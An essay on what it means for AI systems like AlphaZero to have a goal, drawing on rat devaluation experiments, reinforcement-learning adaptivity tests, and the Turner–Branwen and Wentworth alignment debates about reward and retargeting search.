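If every system that represents a goal changes its behaviour, then a system that doesn't change at all has no such goal. This doesn't show whether a system that changes somewhat has the goal. The argument also needs the assumption that the amount of change measures how far a system has the goal. Experiments on rats and on simple learning programs give reasons to doubt that assumption.

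### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal acts for the sake of a goal. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an equally strong aversion to the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, the first group pressed it less than the control group.

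Pressing the lever produced no food during this test, so the rats could not learn from unpleasant mouthfuls to stop pressing. They had to combine what they already knew about the lever, that it gives this food, with what they knew about the food, that it is now bad. Freezing the network in a test of AlphaZero likewise rules out new learning as the cause of any change in play.

Some rats fail the test after long practice and keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat, which psychologists call a habit. The psychologist Mark Bouton explains this in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021). Rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever works throughout a long session. But when Bouton and colleagues rewarded pressing only during a 30-second tone, and only in about half of the tones, rats still passed the test after about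 1,054 rewards. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can turn a habit back into goal-directed action. A rat that fails may therefore still know what the lever is for, even though that knowledge isn't controlling its behaviour at the time.

Rats can also partly pass the test. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session with sugar water as the reward, half the rats immediately got an injection that made them ill. The other half got it six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sugar water. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

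In another experiment, all the rats got the injection immediately, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. The half that did performed the first action less than rats that had tasted plain water.

A stale network produces a similar pattern, with correct choices just before the end of the game and old ones earlier, but the causes differ. Balleine and colleagues think that two separate processes control the two actions, whereas AlphaZero uses one search throughout. The rats also corrected the first action without further practice at the chain. That action evidently depended on an outdated stored value for sugar, which the rats updated by tasting the sugar. AlphaZero's network has no single stored value for winning that a programmer could update this way, because training built the old goal into its estimates for every position.

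### Programs that pass or fail for other reasons

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a version of the test for learning programs. The program moves around a space with an exit at each end. Exit 1 gives a reward of 4 and exit 2 gives 2, so the program learns to head for exit 1 from nearly everywhere. The experimenters then lower exit 1's reward to 1 and train the program close to that exit, where it can discover the change but can't get back to the rest of the space. Finally, they start it in the middle and see whether it goes to exit 2.

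Their measure, regret, adds up the training steps that the program still needs, weighted by how often it fails to reach exit 2 in the meantime. These are results from a simple grid:

| Program | Regret in steps |
|---|---|
| Learned model of the grid, full planning at every step | 0 |
| Same kind of model, one value update per step | 1,720 |
| Same kind of model, one value update per step, ten times as many states | 15,670 |
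| Sarsa, which learns action values without a model | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, another method without a model | 39,520 |

The additional states in the third row differ only in an irrelevant random variable. The first three programs all store the reward for each exit explicitly, yet one of them adapts no faster than Sarsa, which stores no rewards at all. Storing the new reward explicitly is therefore not enough for a program to adapt quickly. The program also has to carry that reward back to the position where it chooses, which is the same bottleneck as in AlphaZero.

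MuZero, which has to learn the new reward from experience, also did poorly. A follow-up study, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), describes it as unable to adapt effectively to a local change in reward, even on simple tasks.

A program can also pass a devaluation test without planning, by recalculating its values for the new reward, as programs that use successor features do. *Reward Bases* describes a version that stores how often the program expects to visit each state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* reports that such a learner can solve reward devaluation tasks but not tasks in which the available routes change.

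The program would fail Van Seijen's test too, because the stored visits describe where the old policy leads. Suppose it stands ten steps from each exit, and rewards lose 3% of their value per step. Walking to exit 1 is now worth 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. After one step toward exit 2, the stored visits lead back to exit 1, so the program values that step at only about 0.69. It therefore still walks to exit 1, although walking to exit 2 is worth 1.47. This test differs from the one the program passes only in how much of the old plan has to change.

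When someone turns a thermostat from 18 to 22 degrees, it switches to the new target immediately and completely, unlike any of these systems. If the amount of change measured how fully a system has a goal, a thermostat would have its goal more fully than AlphaZero or a rat does.

### Playing Frostbite to lose

Lake and colleagues brought the idea of changing a player's goal to video games in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. The paper discusses DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play from about 924 hours of game time. Lake and colleagues then suggest new goals that a person could adopt straight away:

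- get the lowest possible score;
- get as close as possible to 100 points without going over;
- die as quickly as possible;
- touch every ice floe on the screen exactly once;
- beat a friend, but only just.

They argue that changing DQN's goal without retraining it would have "devastating consequences on performance", though they present this as a feature of the design and report no experiment. The design supports their claim, because DQN uses the game's rewards only in training. When it plays, it predicts the future score for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, so a new reward would not change its play. A programmer could make it take the action with the lowest prediction, which might well kill the character quickly, but that wouldn't help it stop at 100 points.

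A tree search with an exact copy of the game could do more, but its success would depend on how soon it could reach each goal. Death is often only a jump or two away, so a short search should find it. Reaching a distant level takes thousands of frames, and the old network would guide almost all of the play. The results would therefore reflect how near each goal is as well as how flexible the program is.

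A person told to "try to lose" has to understand the request and be willing to go along with it. Changing AlphaZero's terminal reward requires neither, so it is closer to giving a rat an aversion than to giving a player an instruction. People also start with years of experience of other games and goals, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge, so they aren't really adopting a new goal without prior learning.

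### Pursuing a new goal badly

The claim that AlphaZero "changes partly" covers two different failures. A strong chess player who tries the losing version for the first time will probably do poorly against a specialist, because they are pursuing the new goal but lack the skill. A player who ignores the new rule and keeps giving checkmate isn't pursuing the new goal at all. Win rates don't distinguish these cases, so the stale networks' 0% at misère Hex doesn't show which failure occurred.

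The program's goal shows more clearly in positions where the search has already found the results of the moves under the new rule. In inverted chess, a program whose network was trained under the old rule will normally avoid a checkmate that it could give on the next move. It is then acting on the new goal, and its poor opening play seems to come from failing to predict where the opening leads.

An important exception is that the program may play a move it has already found to lose, because old leaf values still keep the move's average high. Ignorance cannot explain that mistake. MCTS-Solver prevents it without changing the network or the terminal reward, so whether the program counts as pursuing the new goal in such a position depends on how it combines its search results.

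A stale network also differs from a program with a mixed goal. Suppose that 40% of the results in a stale program's search come from finished games scored under the inverted rule and 60% are old leaf values. A second program scores each *finished game* by weighting the ordinary rule 60% and the inverted rule 40%. Giving checkmate is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 to the second program, so it will keep giving checkmate however long it searches. The stale program declines checkmate as soon as its search reaches it, and longer searches bring the rest of its play into line with the inverted rule. If "partly has the goal" means having a mixed goal, it describes only the second program.

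One could instead say that the stale program fully has the new goal but holds false beliefs about how to reach it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, cites two criteria from Heyes and Dickinson. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome.

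AlphaZero's leaf value combines belief and desire in one number. In inverted chess, a value of +0.8 could reflect a correct belief that checkmate is likely and an old desire for checkmate. It could equally reflect a false belief that the position is good under the new rule. The search uses the number in the same way in both cases, and there is probably no further fact about which description is right. An outcome head separates the two, since its probabilities correspond to beliefs and the score for each result corresponds to a desire. Changing the value of a draw in Leela Chess Zero therefore changes the desire but not the beliefs.

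### Turner and Branwen on AlphaZero

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and the writer Gwern Branwen have argued online about whether AlphaZero optimises its reward. The dispute grew out of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which he argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it during training, and that a trained agent need not aim at reward itself. For example, someone who gets a reward signal from eating pizza may come to want pizza rather than the signal.

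Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Inverting AlphaZero's terminal reward creates this choice, because checkmate, the task it trained for, now loses reward. By this definition, a stale program is a reward optimiser when checkmate is one move away, but usually not in the opening.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust an agent's policy directly and don't plan with a model. Branwen objected that systems that plan, such as AlphaZero, are too important to exclude. Turner replied that the lesson applies to AlphaZero too. Its search relies on a learned evaluation of unfinished positions, so the system as a whole may be optimising something that correlated with reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would accept that AlphaZero optimises reward if most of its optimisation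 came from searching directly on the reward, as it would in a program that worked backwards through the entire game.

Branwen answered that the search converges on the true reward as the tree grows, whatever errors the network starts with. On this view, the network is only a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from recomputing them, and adding a cache doesn't change which function a program computes. The system would therefore lose a game or give up pieces if that brought more reward. As evidence, Branwen pointed to Go programs that give away territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the size of the lead.

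The Go example is evidence against the idea that these programs' main goal is points or captures. It doesn't settle the dispute, because AlphaZero's terminal reward and network both favour winning. While they agree, a program that optimises reward will play the same moves as one that optimises what its network learned. If the terminal reward is changed so that it no longer matches what the network learned to favour, the two programs can choose different moves.

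Once the terminal reward changes, the cache comparison supports Branwen's position less well. A cache is harmless as long as the function it stores stays the same, but when the function changes, a program that reads old entries returns old answers until it clears or recomputes them. AlphaZero recomputes only the positions its search expands, and it reads the cache again at every leaf. Branwen also argued that reward is the primary target because the network's estimates derive from it. A stale network's estimates derive from the *old* reward, so this argument implies that the old reward is the target.

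Much of the remaining disagreement between Branwen and Turner is about how much search they have in mind. Branwen is describing what happens as the search grows, while Turner is describing where the optimisation comes from in a program that people actually run. For any given amount of search, the terminal share roughly indicates whose description fits. Branwen's fits noughts and crosses and perhaps chess endgames, and Turner's fits chess openings better.

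The remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "optimisation target", a term Turner himself suggested the two sides might be using differently. If it means the result that a procedure approaches with unlimited time, AlphaZero's target is the terminal reward, but if it means whatever best explains the moves at the search budget in use, the target varies with the position.

It also matters which system the phrase refers to. The search procedure alone favors neither winning nor losing until someone supplies a score, and it works equally well with either. The whole program adds a budget and a network whose estimates still reflect the old goal. If the system also includes the training loop, training will replace those estimates in time, and Branwen's remark that errors get corrected eventually applies most strongly. Running the search with a network that hasn't been retrained tests only the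 program without the training loop.

### Retargeting a search inside a network

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes retargeting as a way to make advanced AI systems pursue goals people choose. He assumes that training may produce a general-purpose search process inside a network, and that the network's internal concepts match human ones well enough to express the goal. With good enough tools for reading networks, engineers could find the search and the concept and connect them.

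Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system pursues a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. Choosing a safe goal would remain difficult, and he doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system.

The first steps of retargeting AlphaZero are easy because programmers wrote its search and know where the terminal reward goes. This isolates a later difficulty, which is that even when someone sets the search's new target correctly, the heuristics that guide the search can still steer it toward the old one.

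Several people raised this difficulty in the comments on the post. One used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search is retargetable, but its speed comes from specialised heuristics for winning. If the new goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns you ever have, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. This goal is trivial as worded, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, but the same point would hold for a goal such as having as many pawns as possible on move 40.

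Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that a system might choose the best of ten or a million plans, but generating those plans would be most of the work. In AlphaZero, the priors largely determine which plans the search considers, so a network that hasn't been retrained on the new reward still generates plans for the old goal.

Wentworth replied that a search can sometimes produce its own heuristics. He gave the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the remaining distance. In a maze, this estimate can be the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. The method works for any exit, so the heuristic depends on the maze but not on a particular goal.

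The equivalent in king-to-centre chess is to ignore the other pieces and count the king's steps to the centre, which would give a program a usable heuristic without training. It is harder to see what to ignore in inverted chess, where the player has to force the opponent to give checkmate. AlphaZero has no component that builds a heuristic from the goal of either game.

The misère Hex experiments offer some support for both sides. Fine-tuning worked, which suggests that much of what the 11×11 network had learned was not tied to one goal. But before fine-tuning, the search could use only the network's old outputs.

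Other commenters replying to the Stockfish objection conceded that specialised programs are hard to retarget but expected more general systems to differ. One argued that large networks trained on varied data learn techniques that work on many tasks. The original commenter answered that people are general too, yet much better at some tasks than others. Another commenter suggested that reading a search's target would be useful even if changing it worked badly, because developers could retrain the system when they found the wrong target. None of these replies removes the objection for AlphaZero, which learned one game with one scoring rule.

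### An agent with no explicit search

In *Searching for Goals*, which was inspired by Wentworth's post, Thomas Bush looked for goals in an agent with no built-in search. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. It is a network of about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps, that chooses each action directly from its recent observations.

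Bush first tried to find the agent's current goal in its network's activations with linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict a likely goal from those activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's raw observations. An agent that has a pickaxe and is standing next to coal will probably mine the coal, and a probe can predict this without access to a stored goal. Adding the probes' learned directions to the activations also did not make the agent pursue other goals.

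Changing the weights worked better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, with a penalty that kept the weights close to their old values. He then copied the most-changed weights into the original. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

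A small edit can redirect this agent, but finding the edit required training on the new reward, which a devaluation test does not allow. Each new reward also needed its own set of weights, and Bush found no common slot that could hold any goal. He concludes that the agent has reflexes linked to particular goals, which the edit can strengthen, but no long-range reasoning that an edit could direct toward a new goal.

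AlphaZero has a dedicated place for its goal, which a programmer can change without any training, but it then plays poorly because the network's estimates still reflect the old goal. The Craftax agent has no known place to set a goal, but an edit changes its reflexes directly, leaving no separate estimates out of date. How well an agent plays for a new reward therefore doesn't establish whether it has a general way to represent a goal.

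The failed probes don't prove that the agent has no internal goals, since it could store them in a form that linear probes miss. An agent may also have learned to search without having a search algorithm programmed into it. Bush cites work on another network that plans internally by searching in two directions, although its environment left no practical way to retarget it.

### Understanding and awareness

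Devaluation experiments give researchers evidence about whether a rat represents the outcome it is working for, which they can't inspect directly. They don't need a behavioural test to find out whether AlphaZero represents winning in a minimal sense, because its code contains a rule that detects checkmate and a number that sets the value of checkmate. By changing that number, they can measure how much this representation controls play.

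That gives little evidence about whether the program understands winning. One might expect a player who understands it to explain why a position is won, or to recognise what winning in chess has in common with winning in Go. Changing the terminal reward tests neither ability. A program could play every misère game perfectly by comparing numbers that the new rule supplied.

Partial retargeting is even weaker evidence about awareness. *GOALIATH* distinguishes theories that define goals by what an individual pursues, "regardless of awareness or volition", from theories about how striving for a goal seems to the agent. Devaluation tests concern pursuit. The two need to stay separate because people under time pressure adapt less to a moved reward, and it would be strange to conclude from this that they are less aware of wanting it.
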